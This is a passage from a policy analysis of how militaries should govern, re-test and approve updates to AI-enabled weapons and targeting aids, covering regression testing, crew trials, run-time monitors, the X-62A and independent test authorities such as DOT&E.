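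There is a practical case for this arrangement, since the owner knows the system best and three of the department's top officials cannot screen every software patch. But the owner also has a schedule to keep, and a new review adds two more rounds of approval. Past decisions might show how owners interpret "substantially", but DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it has applied the directive.

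A series of small changes is harder to judge. Suppose operators catch 90% of wrong labels with the approved version, and each of ten updates lowers that rate by one percentage point. No single update looks substantial, but after the tenth, operators catch 80%, and wrong engagements have doubled from two to four per 20 wrong labels.

The directive's wording helps because the baseline for judging a modified weapon is the version that passed senior review, not the previous update. But the directive has no rule for adding up small changes and no deadline for doing so. If a programme compares each update only with the one before, the weapon could end up very different from the approved version without anyone noticing.

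Comparing an updated system with the original baseline also takes far fewer trials than comparing it with the previous version, because small losses can add up to one that is easier to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 89%, at the usual 5% significance level, testers would need about 15,000 independent trials of each version. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 200. Running 15,000 trials for every software patch is impractical, so the owner should schedule full comparisons with the baseline, perhaps every six months or every tenth update, whichever comes first.

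Two changes that are harmless separately can also make a system fail when combined. Suppose operators need eight seconds per drone and the army has approved the system for three drones per operator, which divides the crew's 53 seconds into almost 18 per drone. Moving the identification signal into the three-second menu would leave about 15 seconds per drone, and raising the limit to six drones without moving the signal would leave 8.8. Either change alone would pass, but together they would leave 5.8 seconds and the crew would fail. If different offices approve screens and staffing, neither may see the problem, so a programme needs one record of how much of the 53 seconds all the changes have used up.

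### The counter-drone memorandum

On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the use of weapons and sensors against drones. According to the department's press release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, the services are not to repeat a weapon's safety review if the system, "configuration and use case" are the same, unless a "material change" has created a new risk. Such reviews deal mainly with accidents, such as an interceptor launching by mistake. They matter more for counter-drone weapons than for many others, because a weapon that defends a base will often be exempt from senior review.

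According to ExecutiveGov, the memorandum requires approving officials to use existing documentation from other services and agencies when commanders face the same threat. This rule removes some waste. If the Navy has reviewed an interceptor and the Army wants to use the same model in the same way, a second review would probably find very little.

The rule's effect on software depends on what "configuration" means. If it includes the exact version of the model, every update creates a new configuration, and a service may review the system again. If it means only the list of hardware, a service that wants another review must point to a material change that creates a new risk. The wording slightly favours the hardware meaning, because under the other one a system with the same configuration and use could hardly have changed, except perhaps in its surroundings.

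The rule is also somewhat circular, because a review is often how people discover that a change has created a new risk. Judged by its error rate alone, the new model that halved the machine's errors but made the remaining ones harder to spot would look like a safety improvement. Running a short trial with a few crews before deciding whether the change is material would help solve this.

Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon with a change that falls outside its old approval may not go ahead without a new review. Under the memorandum, the default is that the old safety review is enough. Officials who deny a request to use counter-drone equipment must also document their reasons, and the press release mentions no such duty for those who approve one. The release does not mention Directive 3000.09, whose testing requirements presumably still apply.

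*Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) compares the original guidance with Hegseth's corrected copy, dated 5 November. Services now send completed legal reviews to the department's General Counsel through the legal adviser of the counter-drone task force, JIATF-401, rather than through a deputy general counsel for unmanned systems. The corrected copy also removes a line about coordinating a "fielding review" with that deputy's help. None of the changes that Vincent describes affects the rule on repeated safety reviews.

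### When the lawyers must look again

In a weapons legal review, a state checks whether its forces can lawfully use a new or modified weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to review any "new weapon, means or method of warfare". Britain is a party to the protocol, while the United States, which is not, reviews weapons under its own policy.

The article does not mention modifications, so a party has to decide when a modified weapon becomes a new one. The Department of Defense's directive explicitly requires legal reviews of the "acquisition, procurement, or modification" of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Unlike the trigger for senior review, this requirement does not include the word "substantially", and it covers weapons exempt from senior review.

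Repeating the legal review only when a change could alter the answer to a legal question is more workable than repeating it after every change, including a spelling correction in a menu. One such question is whether forces can direct the weapon at a military target and limit its effects. A new recognition model could change that answer, and so could a move from the desert to a city. Another is whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, which depends on the warhead and on whether the targets are people. A faster processor would rarely affect either answer.

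This test requires lawyers to see performance data, since they cannot tell from a description of a new model whether it confuses ambulances with trucks. Under the counter-drone memorandum, they generally have ten days to complete a review. That seems short for a new model, but the ten days start only when they receive the "necessary information". Lawyers could reasonably insist that this includes results from crews using the new version.

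Weapons that keep learning after fielding make the problem much harder. For most military AI, engineers train a model, freeze it before fielding, and later replace it with another frozen version. A weapon that learns in the field would adjust its own weights from what it observes. If 100 drones did this separately, there would soon be 100 different models, and none would be the one that passed the tests.

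The argument for letting a weapon reprogram itself during a mission is that enemies adapt quickly. If they repaint their vehicles every week, a model that engineers update every three months is nearly always out of date, and an outdated model makes mistakes too. The directive addresses this concern by requiring tests before fielding to show that people can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. When people reprogram a weapon, somebody can test the new version, which isn't possible if the weapon reprograms itself in the middle of a mission.

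An enemy could also mistrain such a weapon, for example by driving military trucks with civilian markings until the weapon learns to ignore them or to attack civilian trucks. In its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A weapon that changes its own definition of a target would have trouble meeting that standard.

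Supporters of learning weapons can reply that reviewers could approve the learning process and its limits, much as an army trusts a soldier who continues to learn after basic training. The disagreement is largely about whether engineers can enforce such limits. They probably can for some functions. For example, a drone can learn how its motors behave in cold air without changing which objects it attacks. For target recognition, nobody has publicly shown how to guarantee that every future version stays within tested limits, so freezing that function seems right for now. The weapon could still record what it sees, and engineers could train the next version on the recordings.

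The directive does not directly address weapons that modify themselves. Its flow chart begins when somebody proposes a weapon, or a modification of one, for development or fielding. Nobody proposes the modification when a weapon modifies itself, so nobody would have occasion to decide whether the change is substantial.

### Models that belong to a company

When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can replace the weights, tighten a safety filter or rewrite a hidden prompt without changing the product's name. A staff using the model to rank targets might notice only that the list looks a little different.

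The White House memorandum of June 2026 addresses this risk by requiring agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can, "without Federal Government knowledge and approval", "materially modify" an AI system that forces depend on. A company's promise not to change the model would not be enough if it still could. Agencies will probably need their own copy of the weights, or a server on which the company cannot install anything by itself. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but may grant waivers of up to a year.

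The memorandum does not define "materially" or specify which part of the government must know and approve. A contracting officer could approve an update that the system's testers never hear about. A better contract would require the company to report every change and let the testers decide which ones matter. The company can't judge this well because it may not know, for example, that a crew relies on the model to mention schools.

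A company might also withdraw an old version, as AI companies regularly do with commercial models. The memorandum bars companies from being able to "prevent use of" a system, which seems to cover withdrawal. The contract should still state how long the approved version will remain available, because without that version an army has nothing to go back to if the new one fails.

The government itself may want a change. In January 2026, according to the Arms Control Association, Hegseth ordered a policy under which vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models. A new contract can change the operating envelope by widening the range of permitted missions, even if the model stays the same. If the company also retrains the model to stop refusing certain requests, the weights change too. The test should then include doubtful requests that the model used to refuse, because operators would now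 get answers to them.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of the same month reportedly aims to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. The White House memorandum sets no number of days, but calls for making frontier models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". A headquarters could follow either policy by using a new model to draft reports in the first month and keeping the approved version in its targeting tool until crews had tested the replacement.

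That test, with 22 crews each working for a week with hidden errors, might even fit into thirty days if the crews and errors were ready beforehand. But if three companies each release four models a year, the army would need 22 crews every month. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) asks more broadly whether the Pentagon's buying procedures can keep pace with systems whose data and models keep changing.

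### What the new software instruction records

*Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon), has been in force since 8 September. It covers software from business programs to the code inside weapons, and requires software teams to record the "models, versions, and significant datasets used to generate or test software".

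That is useful but narrower than a baseline. Read literally, the record includes the AI assistant that wrote part of the fire-control program but not the recognition model inside the weapon. The drafters may have wanted both, since the stated purpose includes the "traceability of AI-driven components". The instruction separately requires a software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that must include those from outside suppliers. A programme could list its model there, but neither record expressly covers prompts, thresholds or the crew's procedures, so a programme that wants a full baseline will have to add them.

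Other parts of the instruction can help trigger a retest. For every AI-enabled capability, the owner must set measurable benchmarks, check them before deployment and monitor them continuously in use. If one benchmark were the share of wrong labels that operators reject, a fall in that share could automatically trigger a new trial. A person must also review and approve any AI-generated change to security- or safety-critical functions. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reads the text as suggesting that personnel could be held responsible if things go wrong.

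The instruction also tells teams to treat testing and deployment as "continuous activities, not final gates", and to delegate decisions to the lowest practical level. This is good practice for most software, because a fault is easier to fix within an hour than a year later. But automated tests of code changes don't involve operators, so a change that affects what operators see, how long they have or what they may refuse still needs approval from somebody outside the development team before it is deployed.

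### Matching the evidence to the change

The table combines the directive's triggers with the conditions for human control, and no authority has adopted it. "Tester" means an operational tester from outside the programme. If a change falls into two rows, the stricter one applies.

| Change | Evidence needed | Who should approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Repair to code that does not affect labels, screens, timing or firing | Regression test and a record of the change | The programme's chief engineer |
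| New or retrained model, including a vendor's update | Results on withheld data, then trials with crews on errors the new model makes | Tester, plus senior review if the directive requires it |
| New prompt or threshold | Old and new outputs on the same cases, with crew trials if the number or kind of errors changes | Tester |
| New screen layout or alert | Timed trials with ordinary crews and seeded errors | Tester and the commander who will use the system |
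| New computer, sensor or radio | New calculation of the time for judgment, and some live runs | Chief engineer, or tester if the crew loses time |
| New place, weather or enemy tactic | Trials in the new conditions and a forecast of wrong labels | Tester and commander, plus senior review if the directive requires it |
| New mission or kind of target | New acceptance test and legal review | Commander, tester and lawyers, plus senior review if the directive requires it |
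| Fewer operators, less training or less authority to refuse | Crew trials under the new arrangement | Tester and the official who approved the original pass rule |
| Ability to fire without approval | New human-control claim, new acceptance test and legal review | An official above the programme, plus senior review unless exempt |
| Many small changes | Full comparison with the original baseline | Tester, on a schedule fixed beforehand |

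Wars will sometimes require a change before this evidence exists. The counter-drone memorandum allows interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable, and the same approach could work for software. If an enemy's new drone defeats the old model, a commander might accept the updated model for 14 days, with at most three drones per operator, while testers run the crew trials. The approval should name the version and expire automatically, so that someone has to decide whether to renew it.

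## How can an updated model be re-tested without starting again?

The acceptance test for the counter-drone crew could take 17 crews and 166 trials, and no army will repeat that for every new model. Software engineers' standard way to avoid such repetition is regression testing. They trace which parts of a program a change can affect, rerun the old tests for those parts, and expect every test that passed before to pass again. For example, they don't need to repeat the radio tests after correcting the code that draws the map.

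This works badly for a trained model. Retraining can alter every weight in the network, and nobody can tell from the new weights which aircraft the model will label differently. A model that is right 90% of the time also fails many cases in every version, so a rule that an update must pass every case the old version passed would reject nearly every update. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems gives related reasons why comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, including their opacity and sensitivity to small changes in input. It adds that rapid configuration changes make it harder to generalise from any particular test.

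### Better on average, worse on some cases

Researchers call it a negative flip when a new version of a model gets a case wrong that the old version got right. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) measured negative flips in image classifiers. In one comparison, the error rate on the kinds of object both versions had learned fell from 25.6% with the old model to 22.3% with the new one. Yet 6.1% of the images were negative flips, which means that the new model corrected the old one's errors on about 9.4% of the images.

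Language models can also get worse at some questions while their average score improves. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked three successive OpenAI models 900 benchmark questions, 50 times each. They counted a model as reliably worse on a question if its chance of answering correctly had fallen by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score rose in all three subjects (knowledge, mathematics and following instructions), but the newer model was reliably worse on 5.0% to 8.3% of the questions.

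The next update, to GPT-5.6 Sol, lowered the instruction-following score by 3.9 points under strict scoring, but by only 0.04 points when the scorer ignored small differences in format. An officer reading a target list might never notice such differences, but they might cause a program that reads the list automatically to drop an entry.

It would help testers to predict which cases an update will break. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested signals for this on six updates of smaller open models, such as the new model's confidence and how far its output had moved from the old model's. No signal worked best across tasks and updates. How difficult a case was for the old model did not fully explain which cases broke either, particularly in mathematics and programming. So testers who concentrate on haze and dusk, where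 the old recognition model performed poorly, could miss new errors in clear daylight.

### Forty errors fixed and 25 new ones

Running both versions on the same cases is the most efficient way to find these changes. Suppose testers do this with 2,000 recorded aircraft. On 1,935 of them, the versions are both right or both wrong. The new version corrects 40 of the old one's errors and makes 25 new ones, so it gets 15 more cases right, and its accuracy rises by 0.75 percentage points.

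McNemar's test measures how easily luck could produce such a split. If the versions were equally good, each of the 65 disagreements would be like the toss of a coin, and about half would favour each version. With b errors fixed and c new errors, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 25)² / (40 + 25) = 3.46

If the two versions were equally accurate, a value at least this high would occur by chance about 6% of the time (p ≈ 0.06), which narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for significance. The 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 0.04 percentage points to a gain of 1.54. To measure the change as precisely with a separate set of aircraft for each version, testers would have needed more than 10,000 aircraft per version, assuming both versions were right about 90% of the time.

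The decision should depend mainly on what the 25 new errors are. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 aircraft were friendly. The old version labelled four of them hostile. The new version corrects one of those errors but makes nine new ones, so it labels 12 hostile. A split at least as uneven as nine to one would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. Even if most of the 40 corrections were birds that the old version had mistaken for drones, which would save interceptors and attention, a commander could reasonably refuse an update that triples the number of friendly aircraft labelled hostile. If all 25 new errors involved birds, she could reasonably accept the update, even with a p-value of 0.06.

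The pass rule should therefore set a separate limit for each important kind of error, and the testers must name these kinds before they see the results. If they search through 20 categories afterwards, luck alone will probably make one look significantly worse. Some cases, such as a clearly marked medical helicopter in good light, can have a limit of zero errors.

Two further precautions concern the measurement itself. A language model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so a single run is a poor guide. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, ran old and new versions of two small models ten times on each of 2,000 questions. For one pair, a single run missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were noise. That update had raised accuracy by 1.6 points, with 11.0% of the questions reliably better and 10.3% reliably worse. (Other counts in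 the paper imply about 16% and 14%, so the pattern is more certain than the exact shares.)

The software that runs the test can change too. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a revision of such software that changed 11 test outcomes, which comparing accuracy alone would have hidden. Testers should rerun the old version whenever they revise their tools.

### Which old version?

If a rule allows each update to lose one point of accuracy against the previous version, ten successive updates could all pass while losing ten points in total. If the same allowance is measured against the accepted baseline, the second update fails.

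Xu and Wu's results show how far the two comparisons can differ. The instruction-following score rose 1.9 points with the first update and fell 3.9 with the second, a net loss of 2.0 from the oldest model to the newest. The share of questions on which the model did reliably worse was 8.3% for the first update and 13.3% for the second. When the newest model was compared directly with the oldest, the share was 13.3%, not the sum of the two, because some changes cancelled out. A programme therefore cannot work out the total damage from step-by-step reports, and has to run the accepted version again.

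The army must keep the baseline version of the model in working order, with the computer and settings it needs, and run it on every new test case. If an update scores three points higher than the baseline and passes a full acceptance test, it should become the new baseline. Otherwise, later updates could lose all three points and still pass.

### From impact analysis to rollback

Testers can save most of the effort by first running the tests that take the least effort. In the sequence below, an update moves to the next step only if nothing in the last column happens.

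| Stage | What people do with the counter-drone model | What stops the update |
|---|---|---|
| Impact analysis | Engineers list the changes to data, weights, screens and timing, and the claims in the assurance case that depend on them | Nobody can explain a change |
| Automated tests | The developer runs a fixed set of ordinary cases and past failures overnight | A case with a limit of zero fails |
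| Hidden test set | Outside testers compare the new version with the baseline on cases the developer has not seen | Too many new errors of any named kind |
| Simulation with operators | Ordinary crews face the new version's own errors at full tempo | The crews miss the original pass rule |
| Limited release | One battery uses the new version, with three drones per operator instead of six | A wrong engagement, or an error of a kind nobody expected |
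| Monitoring | Analysts compare refusals, failures and response times with the old version's | A figure crosses a limit fixed beforehand |
| Rollback | The battery rehearses the return to the old version before the release | The old version does not load, or takes too long |

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set like the one in the second row whenever the model, the prompts or the underlying documents change. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook also lists continuous testing and testing after acceptance among its recommended methods.

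Impact analysis cannot predict individual errors, but the type of change gives some idea of the risk. In a small pilot with text classifiers, *Alteron* (2026) found that retraining sometimes raised accuracy while making the model more sensitive to superficial changes to the input. Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, caused only one flagged regression. An army might let a quantized model skip the operator trials if its labels, confidence scores and timing on the hidden set were practically the same as the baseline's, but a retrained model should usually go through the trials.

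### How a hidden test set wears out

Repeated scoring makes a hidden test set less reliable, even if the developer does not cheat. Suppose a company submits 20 versions that are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. On 2,000 cases, the top-scoring version will get about 91.25% by luck, and the company will offer that version to the army. Versions of one model make many of the same errors, so the real effect would be smaller, but it grows as the company keeps adjusting its model to the scores.

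It is less clear how quickly reusing a test makes its scores unreliable in practice. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for a benchmark that researchers had used for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, yet the models that did best on the old images still did best on the new ones. They attributed the fall mainly to slightly harder images rather than years of reuse. This is reassuring for image recognition in general, but a contractor with one product, one customer and a payment that depends on the score has more reason to tune its model to a particular test.

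Testers can keep undisclosed test cases useful for longer by limiting the number of submissions, logging each one, and reporting only whether the model passed and which broad kinds of error it made. If a developer needs to see a failed case to fix the problem, testers should move that case to the fixed set and replace it with a new one.

Replacing all the hidden cases at once would break the comparison with earlier versions, so testers might instead replace a quarter of them every three months, using recent recordings from several sites, and run both the baseline and the new version on the additions. This also measures how much less reliable the old cases have become. If the baseline scores 90% on old and fresh cases alike, while the new version scores 94% on the old cases and 90% on the fresh ones, the four-point gain probably came from tuning to the test.

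### When the crew must be tested again

Operators learn a machine's weaknesses and adapt to them. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2019) showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that an update that makes an AI more accurate can make the person and AI perform worse as a team, because what the user has learned about when to trust the AI no longer applies.

Suppose the old counter-drone model makes 20 wrong hostile labels in a deployment, 16 of them at dusk. The operators know this, so they check carefully at dusk and catch 95% of the errors. They relax by day and catch 70%, so they miss two errors in all. The new model makes only 14 errors, four at dusk and ten by day. If the operators keep their habits, they miss 3.2 errors, even though the new errors are no harder to spot than the old ones.

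The crew therefore needs new trials when errors move to different conditions or kinds of aircraft, even if the new version makes fewer errors overall. It also needs them when the meaning of a confidence score changes. An operator who has learned that labels scored at 0.9 are nearly always right will approve too many of them if the new version is right only 80% of the time at that score. A large fall in the error rate also calls for new trials, because the operator may stop checking the labels.

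These trials must include crews that have used the old version for months, because newly trained operators will not have the habits that cause the trouble. The army should tell experienced crews what has changed, let them practise and then test them. If a company updates its model every two weeks, crews may never have time to learn how any version fails. An army could reasonably use a slightly older model so that it changes less often.

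### What monitoring can catch

Before the limited release, a battery can run the new version beside the old one and show only the old one's labels on the screen. If the two versions disagree as rarely as in the paired comparison, an analyst has to examine only about three aircraft in every hundred. The method can't find errors that both versions make, but those are not regressions.

Letting software choose between the two versions in doubtful cases may not improve accuracy. Sheng and Lu tried a simple form of this by sending the 10% of questions that looked riskiest back to the old model. Of the three examples they describe, one gained 1.8 points of accuracy and the others showed no clear gain, because going back to the old model also undid some of the new model's corrections.

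Once the new version is in use, monitoring takes time to detect a problem. Suppose a battery receives 50 hostile labels a day and its operators normally refuse 2% of them, or seven a week. The army investigates any week with 13 or more refusals, which would happen by chance about once in 37 weeks. If an update doubles the number of wrong labels, this rule has a 64% chance of detecting it in the first week and an 87% chance within two. But if operators catch 90% of the errors, they will approve about three wrong engagements in those two weeks.

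Refusals also reveal only the errors that operators notice. Fewer refusals could mean that the model has improved or that operators have stopped checking its output, and in war nobody may ever identify the wreckage and discover a mistake. Units should therefore keep planting hidden errors in their exercises after an update.

Rolling back to the old version limits further harm, as long as that version still works with the current databases and radios. If the army introduced the update because an enemy had learned to defeat the old model, rolling back restores that weakness. The rollback plan should then include extra precautions, such as a second operator or fewer drones per operator.

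### Approving changes in advance

American medical regulation has a procedure for foreseeable updates. The maker of a diagnostic program normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, the maker can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release the changes it covers without a new application.

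Under the FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, a plan has three parts. The first describes the specific modifications. The second is a protocol, with acceptance criteria, for collecting data, retraining and testing the model, and releasing the modifications. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each modification and of all of them together.

A hypothetical example in a 2019 FDA discussion paper shows when an updated model needs a new review. Software monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. Its maker may retrain it to give fewer false alarms, as long as it detects real emergencies at least as well as before. The maker later finds that the software can predict an emergency 15 minutes ahead. Advertising this would be a new claim, so it would need a new review.

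A plan for the counter-drone model could work similarly. It might let the contractor retrain the model on new recordings of drone types already approved. It would limit each kind of error relative to the accepted baseline and require a crew trial whenever the pattern of errors changed. It would not cover new kinds of target, a lower threshold for hostile labels or any ability to fire without approval. It could expire after a year or six updates, whichever came first. Directive 3000.09 contains no such procedure, though officials could presumably write one into the scope of an approval.

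Several features of the medical system would not carry over. An enemy, unlike a patient, will study the model and may feed it misleading examples. Hospitals usually find out whether an emergency was real, which gives the maker reliable data for retraining, but a counter-drone crew may never learn what it shot down. The FDA is independent of the maker and can take legal action if the maker departs from the plan, while a defence department would be approving changes to a weapon that it wants to use. Pre-approval therefore suits narrow changes that testers can check against known answers. It is less suited to urgent responses to new enemy tactics, which are hard to specify a year ahead.

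### How the X-62A changed so quickly

The X-62A VISTA is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test flight-control software. AI agents flew it on 12 test flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, engineers switched between agents in minutes, and one team could update an agent with flight data and fly it again within hours. The project went from installing the first agents to a dogfight against a human pilot in less than a year. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software changes across 21 flights. That averages nearly 5,000 lines per flight, but line counts are a crude measure of change because one altered threshold can matter more than a thousand other lines.

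The team could work this fast because it did not change the system that protected the aircraft. The Air Current reports that the X-62A's "safety trips", which date from the late 1990s, monitor more than 200 limits and stayed the same when the aircraft received new computers in 2022. The experimental software runs beside the original flight control computer, according to Calspan's *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight*. The aircraft can disconnect that software if it detects an unsafe command, and so can a safety pilot on board. Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to disconnect it during the dogfights.

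The team also increased the difficulty gradually, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* calls "crawl-walk-run". The agents flew defensive manoeuvres first, then offensive ones, and later flew nose to nose with a crewed F-16, as close as 2,000 feet. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), which covers a separate experiment with a neural network flying in formation, required a simulation of every scenario before the flight. It also acknowledges that a safety analysis for a test flight covers only part of what an operational system would need.

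The work has since moved closer to combat tasks. In April 2026 the school tested an agent that used an infrared sensor to steer towards a live target, and it added an agent from an outside supplier. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that engineers finished all the ground testing within three months. Lockheed Martin (2026) counts 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights.

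Most of these figures come from the Air Force and its contractors, who do not report how many updates made an agent worse. The record is still good evidence that engineers can change a flying AI within hours without losing the aircraft. It is much weaker evidence about targeting, because the safety trips check how the aircraft flies and would not react if the agent intercepted the wrong target.

### Run-time monitors

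The safety trips are run-time monitors, separate programs that check a system's behaviour during use and intervene when it approaches a limit. A monitor is usually much simpler than the model it checks, so engineers can test it thoroughly once and keep it when the model changes.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a more gradual monitor on the X-62A. The monitor continuously predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a standard escape manoeuvre at that moment. As the predicted path gets closer to a limit, the monitor mixes more of the escape manoeuvre into the pilot's commands, on a scale from 0 (the pilot has full control) to 1 (the monitor has full control).

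Over five flights in September 2024, a human pilot completed all 14 planned tests, deliberately trying to break limits on height, area and acceleration. The aircraft stayed within the permitted height and area. It exceeded the acceleration limit by fractions of a g because the real controls responded differently from the monitor's simplified model of the aircraft. The mathematical guarantee of safety applies only as far as that model is accurate.

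An update elsewhere in the system can therefore make a monitor unreliable. Suppose a drone flies at 50 metres a second straight towards the edge of its permitted area. If it banks at 45 degrees, the radius of its turn is v²/g, or about 255 metres. With a one-second delay before the turn, the monitor must act about 305 metres from the edge. If new software raises the speed to 60 metres a second, that distance grows to about 427 metres. A monitor that still assumes the old speed would let the drone cross the edge by about 120 metres.

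Monitors work best for limits that a computer can measure. On the counter-drone system, a monitor could block any launch outside the permitted sector or without the operator's approval, whatever the recognition model does. It could also block fire at any aircraft that sends a valid friendly signal. But if a friendly plane's transmitter has failed, as the British Tornado's probably had in 2003, and the model labels the plane hostile inside the permitted sector, the monitor measures nothing that would reveal the error, and only the operator can still prevent the launch.

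## What does an independent assurance authority need?

When preventing a wrong launch depends on the operator, a body outside the programme, called an assurance authority, has to judge whether the evidence that she will prevent one is good enough. Armed forces have already created several such bodies for other dangerous equipment, usually after a failure that killed their own people.

### The Pentagon's test director

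American soldiers in Vietnam died beside jammed M-16 rifles. In 1967 a House subcommittee found that the Army had changed the cartridges' propellant without testing it adequately in the rifle. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* quotes an August 2026 letter in which Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross explain why Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983. They cite the M-16 and the test failures of the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun. The Senate voted 91 to 5 to create the office. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger did not cancel the Sergeant York until August 1985, after it did poorly in operational tests.

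Under the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the President appoints a civilian director with the Senate's consent, "solely on the basis of fitness", and must give Congress reasons for removing the director. The director and staff are independent of the officials who buy weapons, and have access to all the department's records that the director considers necessary. The director can also speak to the Secretary without anyone's approval. This link was once stronger, because the director reported to the Secretary personally. According to the Code's amendment notes, Congress deleted that provision in 1993 and added the right of direct communication a year later.

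These protections depend on having a confirmed director. An official "performing the duties of" director signed DOT&E's most recent annual report. The department can presumably replace such an official with less attention from Congress.

Another provision, the U.S. Code's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, gives the director power over the test. Operational testing of a major programme may not begin until the director has approved the plan and its funding in writing. The programme pays for the tests, so its manager might want to save money by running 59 trials with only two crews, but that plan would need the director's approval. The contractor's employees may not help to run the test, except in jobs they would also do in combat. A simulation alone does not count as an operational test.

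After the test, the director reports whether it was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The defence committees of Congress receive the same text as the Secretary, and the department cannot go beyond the first small production batches until the committees have it.

None of this lets the director veto a weapon. The department may buy a weapon even if the director reports that it does not work. It may also field the weapon before receiving the report, which the director must then submit "as soon as practicable".

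Under the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the armed services' own test agencies run the tests, and the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation analyse the data separately. If testers lose some of the required data, the test remains incomplete unless the director waives the requirement.

The legal definition of operational testing covers "weapons, equipment, or munitions" operated by typical users. That seems broad enough to include a targeting decision aid, which Directive 3000.09 leaves out. But the director's approval is required only for major programmes and those the director adds to the list, so a cheap targeting tool needs approval only if somebody notices it and the director adds it.

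In December 2025 Congress strengthened the office by requiring the Secretary to request enough money for the director to do the job. It also required the director to ensure that testing "supports" the objectives of the acquisition system, which may weaken the office. This requirement could simply mean testing early enough for the results to be useful, but a programme manager could also cite it to oppose a test that would delay a delivery.

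The director's annual report goes to Congress. If it is classified or restricted, Congress must also receive a version that anyone may distribute. The law does not explicitly require the department to publish either version, and Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the department has stopped publishing them.

### A different arrangement for new software

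The same Act of December 2025 created what the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* calls "an alternative test and evaluation pathway". Programmes on this pathway are exempt from the initial operational test, and the director cannot require advance approval of their test plans. In return, the director gets unrestricted access to all the raw test data, which the government must own.

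It is unclear how many programmes this covers. War on the Rocks reads the Act as giving some software programmes access to the pathway without guaranteeing it. But under the U.S. Code, a covered program includes one "relating to software and covered hardware" that began on or after 18 December 2025, and such a program "shall be exempt". Read literally, this wording automatically exempts new programmes of this kind.

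A good argument for the change is that a single large test suits a howitzer better than a recognition model that changes every month, and continuous access to data could help the director notice when an update makes the model worse. However, raw data can't make up for a badly designed test. If the army tested the counter-drone system with two crews, the director could report afterwards that two were too few, but could not have insisted on 17 beforehand.

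The pathway also lets detailed test plans "evolve based on test results". That is sensible for choosing the next scenario, but dangerous if the pass rule can change too. The services could keep the pathway's benefits by fixing the pass rule and sending it to the director before each acceptance test.

### Nimrod and the safety case that became paperwork

On 2 September 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the government's independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that escaped fuel had most likely reached a hot air duct.

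The Nimrod had a safety case, an assurance case whose main claim is that a system is acceptably safe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the ministry's project team produced it between 2002 and 2005, and it should have identified the danger. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems handed over its part with about 40% of the hazards still open.

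The project also had an independent adviser, the company QinetiQ. According to Haddon-Cave, it approved the work without having properly read BAE Systems' reports. This is perhaps the most useful finding for anyone designing an assurance authority, because QinetiQ was a separate company with qualified engineers, yet nobody had made sure that it examined the evidence.

Haddon-Cave also blamed years of cuts and reorganisation for weakening the ministry's airworthiness system, and recommended a new independent regulator. The ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010. In 2015 the ministry placed it within a new Defence Safety Authority, alongside the regulators for land, sea, nuclear and explosives safety. The Defence Safety Authority audits units, investigates accidents and can restrict or stop an activity on safety grounds.

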